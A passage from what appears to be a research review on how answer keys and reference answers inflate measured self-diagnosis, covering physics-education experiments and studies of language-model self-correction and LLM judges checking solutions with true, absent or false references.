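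The second midterm problem was much closer to its quiz. In it, the cartoon character Fred Flintstone slides off a dinosaur into his car, which then rolls up a hill. Every group did reasonably well, and none of the differences in physics scores was significant. The control group, which had done no self-diagnosis, did about as well as the two outline classes.

In *Learning from mistakes*, a later summary of the experiments, Mason, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2016) find encouragement in the textbook group's midterm average of 51% on the hard problem, against 35% for students with the worked solution. They suggest that students who had struggled to diagnose their mistakes were more motivated to study the full solution when they got it. That is plausible, but nobody recorded how the students used the solution outside class. The explanation also concerns what students learned after the exercise,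 so it doesn't make the self-diagnosis score a better measure of what they could do at the time.

The researchers separately scored presentation, meaning whether students noticed that they had left out a diagram, a plan or a check of the answer. On the hard quiz, students with the rubric scored 0.42, while the worked-solution and textbook groups scored 0.10 and 0.12. The difference is unsurprising because the rubric specifically covered these omissions.

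On the next midterm, the outline group scored 0.44 for presentation, and the other groups, including the control group, scored between 0.41 and 0.46. The students who had been best at noticing these omissions with a rubric were no better at avoiding them without one. After the easier quiz, one of the two outline classes beat the control group, 0.53 to 0.47, but the other did not. Mason argues that good presentation is a habit that takes students more than one or two sessions to develop.

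### Did better diagnosticians get better exam results?

The researchers also calculated the correlation between self-diagnosis and midterm physics scores within each group, because group averages can't show whether an aided score predicts later performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two scores have no linear relationship.

| Group | Hard quiz | Easier quiz |
|---|---|---|
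| Outline and rubric | 0.35 | −0.26 and 0.26 |
| Worked solution | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Textbook | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Only the 0.53 was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.01. The later summary puts it at 0.54.

Mason, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Diagnosis, Scaffolding and Transfer*, interpret these results with three patterns that they had worked out in advance. In a "weak" intervention, strong students diagnose their mistakes well and weak students do not, so the gap between them stays the same. In a "superficial" one, weak students get good self-diagnosis scores by copying differences from the solution, but learn nothing that helps them later. In a "meaningful" one, weak students understand their mistakes and catch up. Each should produce different correlations:

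| Pattern | Quiz and self-diagnosis | Self-diagnosis and midterm | Quiz and midterm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Superficial | None | None | Positive |
| Meaningful | None | Positive | None |

The textbook group on the easier quiz matched the "meaningful" pattern. Mason and colleagues infer that these students had to search for a relevant example and work out how it applied, so a good score reflected real understanding. They suspect that the students with more help could score well by noting which equations were missing.

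If this idea is right, it matters for self-critique in language models. Help would raise the score but also make it less informative, because good and bad reviewers could both do well by comparing their work with the answer.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The other groups matched none of the three patterns. They did not match the "superficial" one because their quiz scores did not correlate significantly with their midterm scores. The explanation also fits awkwardly with the easier quiz, where about half of the students who had missed a principle failed to report the omission with a complete solution in front of them. Students who were mechanically comparing equations should have caught it.

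A bigger problem is that the patterns depend on reading non-significant correlations as zero, and the groups were too small to justify that. With 23 to 31 students, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant, and a real correlation of 0.4 would miss that threshold about half the time. On the hard quiz, the published p-values imply that only about 13 to 23 students per group had both scores, which raises the threshold to between about 0.4 and 0.55.

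In Mason's thesis, quiz scores and self-diagnosis scores on the easier quiz were not significantly correlated within any group, as the "meaningful" pattern requires. When Mason combined the groups, the correlation was 0.23 (p = 0.01). Mason concludes that the initial gap between stronger and weaker students remained. The three-pattern analysis of the same students would suggest the opposite for the textbook group.

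The 0.53 is also uncertain, since with 23 students the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.77. It is not clearly different from the 0.32 in the worked-solution group (p ≈ 0.4 for the difference). The two outline classes had identical help but produced correlations of −0.26 and 0.26, which suggests how much these figures can vary for reasons unrelated to support.

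There were seven such correlations. If none were real, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.01 is about 7%. The link in the textbook group may well be real, but confirming it would take a larger experiment.

### What the exams did not measure

The midterms tested whether students could solve new problems without help, not whether they could find mistakes in their own solutions. A student might become good at solving collision problems but remain poor at checking work, or the reverse. The experiments therefore measured self-diagnosis only when students had help.

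The students also had time to learn between the self-diagnosis and the midterm. For the hard quiz, the gap was at most a week, and the solution was posted on the course website before the midterm. For the easier quiz, the gap was nearly a month, and the solution was also available. Students could study the solutions alone or with friends. A weak correlation might mean that the aided score was a poor guide to ability at the time, or that the students who had done badly learned the material afterward.

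It is also somewhat unclear how little help the textbook group had. *Identifying Differences in Diagnostic Skills between Physics Students* (Cohen, Mason and colleagues, 2016), a companion to the paper on scoring with the same main title, says that these students received "merely the final result". The paper on the three patterns first says that they received the final answer, then that they had only the textbook and notes. Mason's thesis mentions only the textbook and notes, and says that the students did not have the solution.

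These accounts are compatible if the students had the final answer without the working, as the later summary describes. In that case, even the students with the lowest score, 0.24 on the hard quiz, had a reference answer as well as a textbook. Either way, every group had some help beyond its own solution when diagnosing its mistakes. The fall from 0.73 to 0.24 measures the effect of reducing help, and the fall to an unaided score could be larger.

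A direct test would have the same students diagnose one solution with support and a comparable one without it, close enough together that they couldn't learn much in between. Half of them would do the unaided task first, so that practice didn't favour either condition.

### Comparing solutions without understanding the difference

Safadi and Yerushalmi, in *Students' Perceptions of a Self-Diagnosis Task*, looked more closely at what students write when they compare their own solution with a complete one. They studied 180 high-school physics students in nine classes at Arabic-speaking schools in Israel. The students had to calculate how high a rocket launched from Mars would rise, using measurements of a falling ball to work out the planet's gravity. In the next class they received a photocopy of their work and a sample solution, and wrote down where they had gone wrong and why. Their teachers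 did not show them how to do this or give individual feedback.

Although 90% of the students identified at least one important difference between the two solutions, only 45% gave an explanation suggesting that they had corrected a mistaken idea. The students therefore look much better at finding their errors by the first measure than by the second.

Two students noticed that their solutions lacked the graph in the sample, but only one explained why the graph mattered. The first wrote, "I did not plot a graph at all." The second wrote that using a single point from the table had made the value for gravity less accurate, and that plotting all the measurements would have been better.

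Four in ten students also listed at least one difference from the sample solution that was not a mistake, such as giving less detail or calculating the quantities in another order. Safadi and Yerushalmi conclude that students treated the sample solution as an "ultimate template" and took departures from it as flaws. In an experiment on error-finding, some of these reports would count as false alarms caused by the sample solution.

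The 45% figure could be too low, because some students may have understood a mistake without writing an explanation. The study also had no group without a sample solution and no later test, so it can't show how many of the errors students would have found alone. It does support the suspicion that students can identify differences without understanding them.

Research on memory gives a reason to expect that students will misjudge how well they would do without help. In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (2005), the psychologists Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork asked people to study pairs of words and predict how well they would recall the second word when later shown only the first. People were particularly overconfident about pairs whose connection seems obvious when both words are visible but is hard to think of from the first word alone. Koriat and Bjork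 call this foresight bias.

Their experiments tested memory for words, which is very different from checking a physics solution, but a student with a worked solution is in a similar position. Once students see the momentum equation, it seems obvious that the skateboard problem needed it, and they may feel certain they could spot the same omission next time.

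## How much of the early gains in self-correction came from the answer key?

Early in 2023, several groups reported that language models reasoned better after criticising and revising their own answers. Huang and colleagues then made the direct comparison that the physics experiments lacked. They repeated some of the language model experiments without the answer key, and the improvement disappeared.

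The early experiments mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But an answer key still raises a score in the same way, and these experiments show how large the effect can be.

### Revising until the answer is right

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), a method designed mainly to help a model operate a computer. The researchers also tested it on eight sets of reasoning questions. GPT-3.5 could criticise and revise each answer up to twice, and the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the answer key.

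Scores rose on all eight sets. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy went from 77.95% to 85.43%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it went from 64.56% to 68.11%.

Kim and colleagues disclosed their use of the answer key. They wrote that without it the model tended to find fault with correct answers, and they put the unaided scores in an appendix. In those results, revision lowered accuracy on seven of the eight sets, including GSM8K (to 72.83%) and CommonSenseQA (to 46.06%), and raised it by 0.4 points on the other. The computer tasks required no answer key, because the model revised its plan once and its actions until the computer could execute them.

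In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write a note after each failed attempt about what had gone wrong, then try again with its latest notes. One of their tests used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the key and signalled success or failure. The model retried only the questions it had failed. When GPT-4 also had the relevant passages, its accuracy rose from 68% to 80%.

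The answer key can't explain all of that improvement. Models that retried failed questions without writing notes didn't solve any of them. In a separate comparison, a model that saw its previous attempt gained eight more points when it also wrote notes. So the notes seem to have helped the model correct an answer once it knew the answer was wrong.

For programming, Shinn and colleagues replaced the key with tests that the model wrote and a computer ran. On 50 hard problems in Rust, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 60% to 68%. When the model reflected on its programs without running tests, the rate fell to 52%. Shinn and colleagues think the model could not tell which programs already worked, and so made harmful changes. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, but it matches what Kim and colleagues found when they removed the key.

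### The same experiments without the key

Huang and colleagues used mostly the same prompts as the original studies and allowed up to two rounds of revision. They first used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, then repeated the test without it. They gave GPT-3.5 all 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions but, to save money, gave GPT-4 a random 200 from each. Both models answered the same 100 HotpotQA questions, without access to Wikipedia.

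| Model and test | First answer | Revised with oracle labels | Revised twice without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

In all six cases revision helped with the labels and hurt without them. The whole net gain depended on the answer key.

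One of their examples shows how revision can make a correct answer wrong. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5, so 30 days of yogurt cost $75. GPT-3.5 got this right at first. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake and changed the total to $37.50. With oracle labels, the process would have stopped at $75.

The score fell much further on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often seem relevant to the question, so a prompt to look for problems can push the model towards one of them. They tried other feedback prompts on GSM8K, and none improved the score. They also warn that searching for a better prompt would mean using the answer key again, since a researcher needs the correct answers to know which prompt works best.

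On CommonSenseQA, removing the labels also reversed the ranking of the two models. With oracle labels, GPT-3.5 scored four points higher than GPT-4, though that gap could be due to chance because GPT-4's sample was smaller. Without labels, GPT-4 scored 38 points higher.

### Why the label helps

Suppose a model initially answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. When it revises, it spoils a share *h* of its right answers and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy after revision is then:

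a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the right answers the model keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers it corrects. With an oracle label, *h* is zero and the accuracy becomes a + (1 − a)r, which can't be lower than *a*.

Without the label, revision helps only if the model repairs more answers than it spoils. If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers it repairs, and h the share of right answers it spoils, then r/h must be greater than a/(1 − a). That threshold is about 3.1 at an initial accuracy of 75.8% and about 21 at GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair, so it can judge its work better than a weaker model and still gain less from revising it.

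The formula also shows that GPT-3.5 did badly on CommonSenseQA without labels because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, so it must have spoiled at least 45% of its right answers, even if it repaired nothing. With labels, it repaired 57% of its wrong answers, often on a second or third try.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies an equivalent formula to repeated revision of the answer to a single question. If *h* and *r* stay the same in every round, the chance of a right answer approaches r/(r + h), whatever its starting value. With an oracle label, *h* is zero and the limit is 100%, so any model that occasionally repairs a wrong answer will get a perfect score given enough rounds.

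More recent work supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from protecting right answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models whether each answer was right or wrong before asking for a revision. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary self-reflection, by amounts ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o, and much of the gain came from keeping right answers. Most of the models corrected fewer of their wrong answers than the study's comparison baseline did.

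Some apparent damage may have nothing to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes revisions that the grading program counted as wrong because it could not find a final answer, often in text that had been cut short. With better prompts, the same small and medium-sized models appeared to gain from revision, but nearly all of the change came from whether the program could read the answers. Huang and colleagues added formatting instructions to reduce this problem, but *h* in their experiments could still include some unreadable answers.

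### A guesser with the answer key

Huang and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that replaces wrong answers with random guesses on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. The baseline starts with the model's first answer. If that doesn't match the answer key, it picks at random from the other four options, and if that pick is also wrong, from the remaining three.

The first guess is right a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of cases need a second guess, which is right a third of the time and so corrects another quarter of the wrong answers (3/4 × 1/3). After two rounds, the guesser has corrected half of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of its answers wrong, so this adds 12.1 points and brings accuracy to 87.9%. After four rounds, the guesser has tried every option and scores 100%.

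GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% with the same help, less than two points better than guessing. It repaired about 170 of 295 wrong answers, compared with about 148 for the guesser. The difference is probably not just luck, but it is small for a model that is supposed to be finding its errors. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, well below the 91.0% that guessing would have produced from its first answers.

The original RCI result looks even weaker by this standard. In Kim and colleagues' test on CommonSenseQA, RCI raised accuracy from 64.56% to 68.11%, while a guesser starting from the same score would reach 82.3% in two rounds. RCI got 61.81% on StrategyQA, another of their tests, where the questions are yes-or-no and switching every answer that the key marked wrong would give a perfect score.

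The comparison slightly favors the guesser, which never repeats an option that the key has ruled out. The RCI prompt asks a model to look for problems without stating that its answer is wrong, and a model that keeps its first answer wastes the attempt. The calculation also doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the answer could be any number and a random guess would almost never be right. GPT-3.5 corrected 35% of its wrong answers there, so it was clearly doing some useful arithmetic.

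Even so, the model might have done as well without an answer key by solving each problem several times and choosing the most common answer. Huang and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with a slightly different version of GPT-3.5. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, the most common of three answers 82.5%, and the most common of six 85.3%. Revision with oracle labels, which used up to five calls to the model, scored 84.3%.

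Oracle labels still have a legitimate use in measuring correction separately from detection. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) explicitly uses them for this purpose. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 67% to 94% on CommonSenseQA when given labels showing which of its answers were wrong. This is best read as a result about correction, and it needs a comparison with guessing, since four more guesses would give 100%.

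### Weak first answers

An experimenter can also make self-correction look good by starting with a bad answer. This is the second main complaint in the 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, after the use of oracle labels. They argue that a fair test should start with the best answer the model can give using the same information. Otherwise, the revision prompt may only add instructions that the first prompt should have included.

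Their most striking example is Self-Refine, a method that Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. In one of its tests, a model wrote a reply in a conversation and then improved it. The prompt for the first reply listed "not interesting" among the desired traits. The feedback prompt then called for a score on how interesting the reply was, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of a better first prompt. Another Self-Refine test asked for text that used 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt didn't clearly require all of them. In their replication with GPT-3.5, the first attempt covered 53.0% of the words, and self-correction raised this to 61.1%. When they used a simple prompt that asked for all of the words, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

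That test used no answer key, so removing oracle labels is not enough to make an experiment fair. Weak prompts also make the improvement look bigger, because they lower the score before revision, whereas labels raise the score after it.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work published up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone in general tasks under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also found that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program.

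Kamoi and colleagues identified feedback as the bottleneck, since models could often improve an answer when they had reliable information about what was wrong with it. They recommended measuring the quality of feedback directly, for instance by reporting how accurately the model detects errors. Huang and colleagues' scores show that unaided revision made the answers worse, but they don't measure how often the model recognised a wrong answer and then failed to fix it.

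### Supplying the error's location

Tyen and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. They tested five models on 2,186 solutions that PaLM 2 had produced for five kinds of puzzle. Finding the errors did not take special expertise, and the human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models, gave the right verdict on only 52.87% of the solutions, either by naming the exact step where the error occurred or by correctly reporting that there was no error.

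PaLM 2 did far worse at finding errors in its own work. Given a whole faulty solution at once, it located the mistake less than 6% of the time on every kind of puzzle, and it usually found no mistake.

The benefit of restarting from the true faulty step, rather than a random one, varied between puzzles:

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Wrong answers repaired: random step | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random step |
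|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing where the error was helped on every puzzle, which supports Tyen and colleagues' view that finding errors was the main obstacle. But their claim that models can correct errors once they know the location overstates the results, because most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The model also had very little to diagnose, because the researchers discarded the faulty step for it and generated up to eight replacements to get a different one.

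Unlike an oracle label, the error's location did not protect every right answer. Some solutions reached the right answer despite a faulty step, and restarting them sometimes led to a wrong one. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking puzzles, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. By the formula above, a model that starts at about 87% would neither gain nor lose accuracy. This estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of only 45 right answers, three of which became wrong.

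### Revealing more and more of the answer

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, varied how much help a model received after a wrong answer. Nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. In the simplest condition, the model learned that its answer was wrong and tried again. In the others, it first wrote itself guidance, ranging from keywords about its error to a complete step-by-step solution.

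The models wrote this guidance after seeing the correct answer. A program then blanked out the answer's letter and wording, except in one condition where they stayed visible to show the highest score a model could reach.

Every kind of help improved every model's score. Explanations, instructions and worked solutions helped more than keywords, general advice or a plain second attempt. Renze and Guven acknowledge that the more detailed guidance gave indirect clues to the answer. A worked solution written by someone who knows the answer can lead straight to it, even with the last line missing.

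Their abstract presents the result as evidence that models improve "through self-reflection", without mentioning that the models had seen the answers. The experiment shows that models can use information about a mistake to correct it, and that more revealing information helps more. It can't show that a model detects its own errors, because the answer key was used to identify all of them.

The plain second attempt also improved scores. Renze and Guven suggest that the model either took more care or chose its second most likely answer. In the latter case, the model wouldn't have needed to find an error.

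They report that all of these improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test they used makes that easy to achieve. It compares the number of questions that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. Since the models never revised a right answer, the second number was always zero, and 11 repaired answers out of 1,000 would be enough to reach that threshold. A model that got 200 five-option questions wrong could easily pass by guessing once at each from the remaining options, which would repair about 50.

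Renze and Guven left out the models' correct answers to reduce the cost of the experiment, so we can't know how many of them the models would have changed to incorrect ones.

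## How much worse are models at finding errors when the answer is taken away?

Experiments with oracle labels mostly measure whether a model's answers improve after revision. A researcher can measure error-finding directly by having a model check the same finished solution with and without the reference answer, then comparing the verdicts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon and colleagues' September 2026 study of hard physics questions, is the most detailed experiment of this kind.

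### The same physics solutions, with and without the answer

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had the right answer but an error in an earlier step. The researchers did not plant any of the errors.

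Eight models then checked every solution: Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. Of these, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written solutions.

Each checker had to say whether the solution contained an error and name the first false step. The four main conditions differed in what the checker knew about the answer:

- BLIND: the question and the solution, with no reference answer.
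- HINT: the reference answer as well, described as a proposal that might be wrong.
- CERT: the reference answer, described as known to be correct, with a warning that a right answer can follow from a false step.
- REVISE: the checker's own BLIND verdict, followed by the certified answer and an invitation to change the verdict.

Averaged over the eight checkers, the results without the answer and with the certified answer were:

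| | Without the answer (BLIND) | With the certified answer (CERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions flagged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Sound solutions flagged (false alarms) | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| Detection minus false alarms | 27.4 points | 59.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |

Without the answer, the checkers missed more errors and raised more false alarms, and the gap between their detection and false-alarm rates shrank by more than half. An unverified answer helped about half as much as a certified one, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.712.

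These averages cover very different models. Without the answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones, a difference of 69 points, while the two Qwen models and DeepSeek V4 Flash were barely better than chance. The fall to 27 points is therefore specific to this group of checkers and does not measure the unaided ability of the best current models.

Even with the certified answer, the checkers did worse on average than simply comparing final answers, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.888. The certified answer also didn't help them find errors in solutions that ended with the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues' figures imply that it raised the detection rate from about 65% to 95% when the final answer was wrong, but that the rate fell from about 52% to 44% when the final answer was right.

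The apparent fall may be due to chance, because there were only 24 such solutions and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of 3. Most of the errors in these solutions were also harmless, such as a false claim corrected later in the solution, and only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well models find serious flaws in solutions that reach the right answer. It is much stronger evidence that the overall gain came from solutions whose last line showed they were wrong.

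### Finding the faulty step

The answer helped the checkers less with locating an error than with detecting one:

| Result for the 107 faulty solutions | Without the answer | With the certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named the first false step exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Named an earlier step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Named a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |

When the checkers were given the answer, the share of errors they missed fell by 22 points, but the share they located exactly rose by only 12. They seem to have placed many of the newly detected errors too late in the solution. Among the faulty solutions they flagged, they named the right step in about 42% without the answer and 45% with it.

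Yeadon and colleagues suggest that checkers given the answer work backwards from the conclusion. An example from their instructions to human annotators shows how this could lead a checker to flag a later error instead of the first one. In step 2 of a solution, an object starts at height 2R instead of the R given in the question. Step 7 contains a separate mistake, which determines the final number. A checker that works back from the wrong number will reach step 7 first and may stop there.

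The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because it didn't record the order in which the checkers examined the steps. The errors they missed without the answer may also have been harder to find. Given the answer, a checker can tell that such a solution is wrong, but it may still miss the original error and flag a more obvious consequence of it.

In another condition, checkers saw the solution one step at a time. They named the right step in only 19.6% of the faulty solutions and missed 42.2% of the errors, which is consistent with some reliance on the ending. But they also had to give a separate verdict on every step, so hiding the ending may not explain the poor results.

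The location of an error was also sometimes debatable. Two independent reviews, one by physicists and one by language models, named the same first false step in only 51% of the cases where both named one. In the 19 solutions where both reviews and the final label agreed, giving models the certified answer raised how often they located the error exactly from 38% to 63%. The answer may therefore help models locate errors more than the full results suggest, although these 19 errors were probably clearer than most.

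Checkers located errors most often, 41.8% of the time, in the REVISE condition, where they committed to a verdict before seeing the answer. Seeing the answer then led them to flag 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions in which they had missed an error. They also withdrew correct flags from faulty solutions with right answers 19 percentage points more often after seeing the answer than after the researchers simply asked them to reconsider.

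### How large is the drop in other tasks?

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 2,000 answers to questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy here equals balanced accuracy.

| Judge | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
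| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The average drop of 13 points is close to the 16-point drop in the physics experiment, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing, because Yan and colleagues also changed the instructions when they supplied the reference. They told the judges to compare only the final results, to "not consider whether there are any errors in the process", and not to work out the right answer themselves.

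A judge that scored 95.8% under these instructions was very good at recognising whether two answers were equivalent. That can be difficult, for instance when one is an unsimplified formula, but it doesn't require checking the solution for errors. Without the reference, the judge had a different task, which was to work out whether the answer was right. A judge gets no credit in either score for noticing bad reasoning behind a right answer. Yan and colleagues report only overall accuracy for this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from false alarms.

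An earlier study with the same lead author as the physics experiment, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), tested five models as markers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models marked answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. The average of their marks differed from the human mark by 8.3% of the available marks with the official solution and by 12.7% without it. Individual human markers differed from the agreed mark by 5.1%. These were mostly short questions worth one or two marks, which may be why the models did fairly well without the solutions.

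Seeing the correct answer does not help every model. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six models judge whether an AI agent had called the right software tools, with the right inputs and in the right order, and compared their scores with those of a program that knew the correct sequence of calls. Seeing that sequence lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with the program by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points. Verma and colleagues suspect that these models relied too heavily on the correct sequence and judged less for themselves.

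The reference mattered more when requests were harder to interpret. As difficulty rose, agreement fell 1.5 times as fast without the reference as with it. On the hardest requests, agreement without the reference was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, though they ranged from a fairly small open model to the largest commercial ones.

### What a wrong reference reveals

A checker that does better with a correct reference answer may still be examining the reasoning and using the reference as a clue, or it may mostly be comparing the solution's final answer with the reference. Giving the checker a false reference helps distinguish these possibilities, because a checker that examines the reasoning should sometimes detect that both the reference and the solution are wrong.

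Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong final answers and gave them to seven of their eight checkers, presenting each solution's own wrong answer as the certified one. They changed nothing else in the prompt. They left out Kimi K3 because its answers vary randomly from run to run. The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer.

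In 177 cases, a checker without any reference had named the first false step exactly. When given the true answer, it passed only 2 of those solutions, but when given the matching false answer, it passed 98 (55%). Being a better checker gave no protection against the false answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these faulty solutions without an answer and 19% with the false one.

For 50 sound solutions, the researchers also labelled another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct. The checkers then flagged 58 percentage points more of these solutions. In 83% of the new flags, the checker placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion, where the researchers had found nothing wrong. This fits the idea that checkers work backwards, starting from a mismatch between the answers and then looking for a step that could explain it.

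It can be reasonable for a model to rely on an answer that the prompt describes as known to be correct, but its score then reflects both its ability to check an argument and the reliability of that answer. Reference answers can also be wrong without anyone planting an error. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

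The models in the marking study also relied on the solutions they were given, even when those were wrong. The researchers corrupted the official solutions, for example by making a number ten times too large or reversing its sign. The error in the average mark rose to 31.6% of the available marks, two and a half times the error with no solution. The models still mostly ranked better answers above worse ones. Their marks had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human marks, compared with 0.85 when they had no solution. The models were instructed to mark strictly by comparison with the solution, so they relied on it partly because they were told to.

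### Why judges sometimes overrule the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found a seemingly opposite result. They had thirteen models grade answers to factual questions against reference answers, some of which they had replaced with wrong ones. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the false reference and the answer to be graded were "Bing Russell". A model following its instructions should have accepted the answer, but one model rejected it because the enemy is really the tiger Shere Khan.

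On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the wrong answers that matched a randomly chosen wrong reference answer. GPT-5 accepted 98.7%, so not every model overrules the reference.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a wrong reference can create two different situations:

| | Physics checkers and markers | GPT-4o on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
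| The answer is right but contradicts the wrong reference | Often flagged it or marked it down | Rejected 91.7% |
| The answer is wrong but matches the wrong reference | Usually accepted it | Accepted 26.8% |

GPT-4o mostly rejected right answers that contradicted the reference, as the physics models did. It accepted an answer, roughly, only if both the reference and what it had learned in training supported it. Other models followed the reference less often. On school science questions with random wrong references, Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 23.1% of the right answers, although its instructions required it to reject all of them.

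The real disagreement between the two experiments is over wrong answers that match a wrong reference, and the plausibility of the reference explains much of it. In Lee and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in both experiments, accepted 54.3% of the wrong answers when the false reference was random, but 98.4% when GPT-5 had invented a plausible one. In the physics experiment, where the false references came from serious attempts at the question, the model flagged wrong answers 81 percentage points less often when it was given the matching false reference than when it was given the true one.

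How much the judge knows also matters. Lee and colleagues found that judges more often followed a false reference on questions about fast-changing facts, where they probably had weaker beliefs. When the replacement reference matched a judge's own mistaken belief, the judge graded about as accurately as it did with the original reference. A model probably knows who Mowgli's enemy is, but is much less likely to know the answer to a very hard physics question. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the physics checkers gave up more than half of the errors they had already located correctly.

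In factual question answering, judges also defer to reference answers when the list of those answers is merely incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset marked incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave the 26 answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that also had facts retrieved from Wikipedia.

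Both findings can be true because a model's judgments depend on both the reference and its prior beliefs, and the influence of each varies with the model, the question and how believable the reference is. The physics result is more worrying for anyone interpreting an aided score, since people usually test self-critique on hard problems with credible references.

### Did any of the models check their own work?

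Most of this evidence comes from models checking work by other models:

| Experiment | Who wrote the work | Did a model check its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, error-finding | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro did, for a third of the solutions |
| Yan and colleagues | 22 models | Two of the twelve judges did, for about 4% of the answers each |
| Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, marking | GPT-3.5 | No |
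| Verma and colleagues | Four open models and GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 did, alongside other models' work |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, told which answer to give | GPT-4o graded sentences it had written to order |
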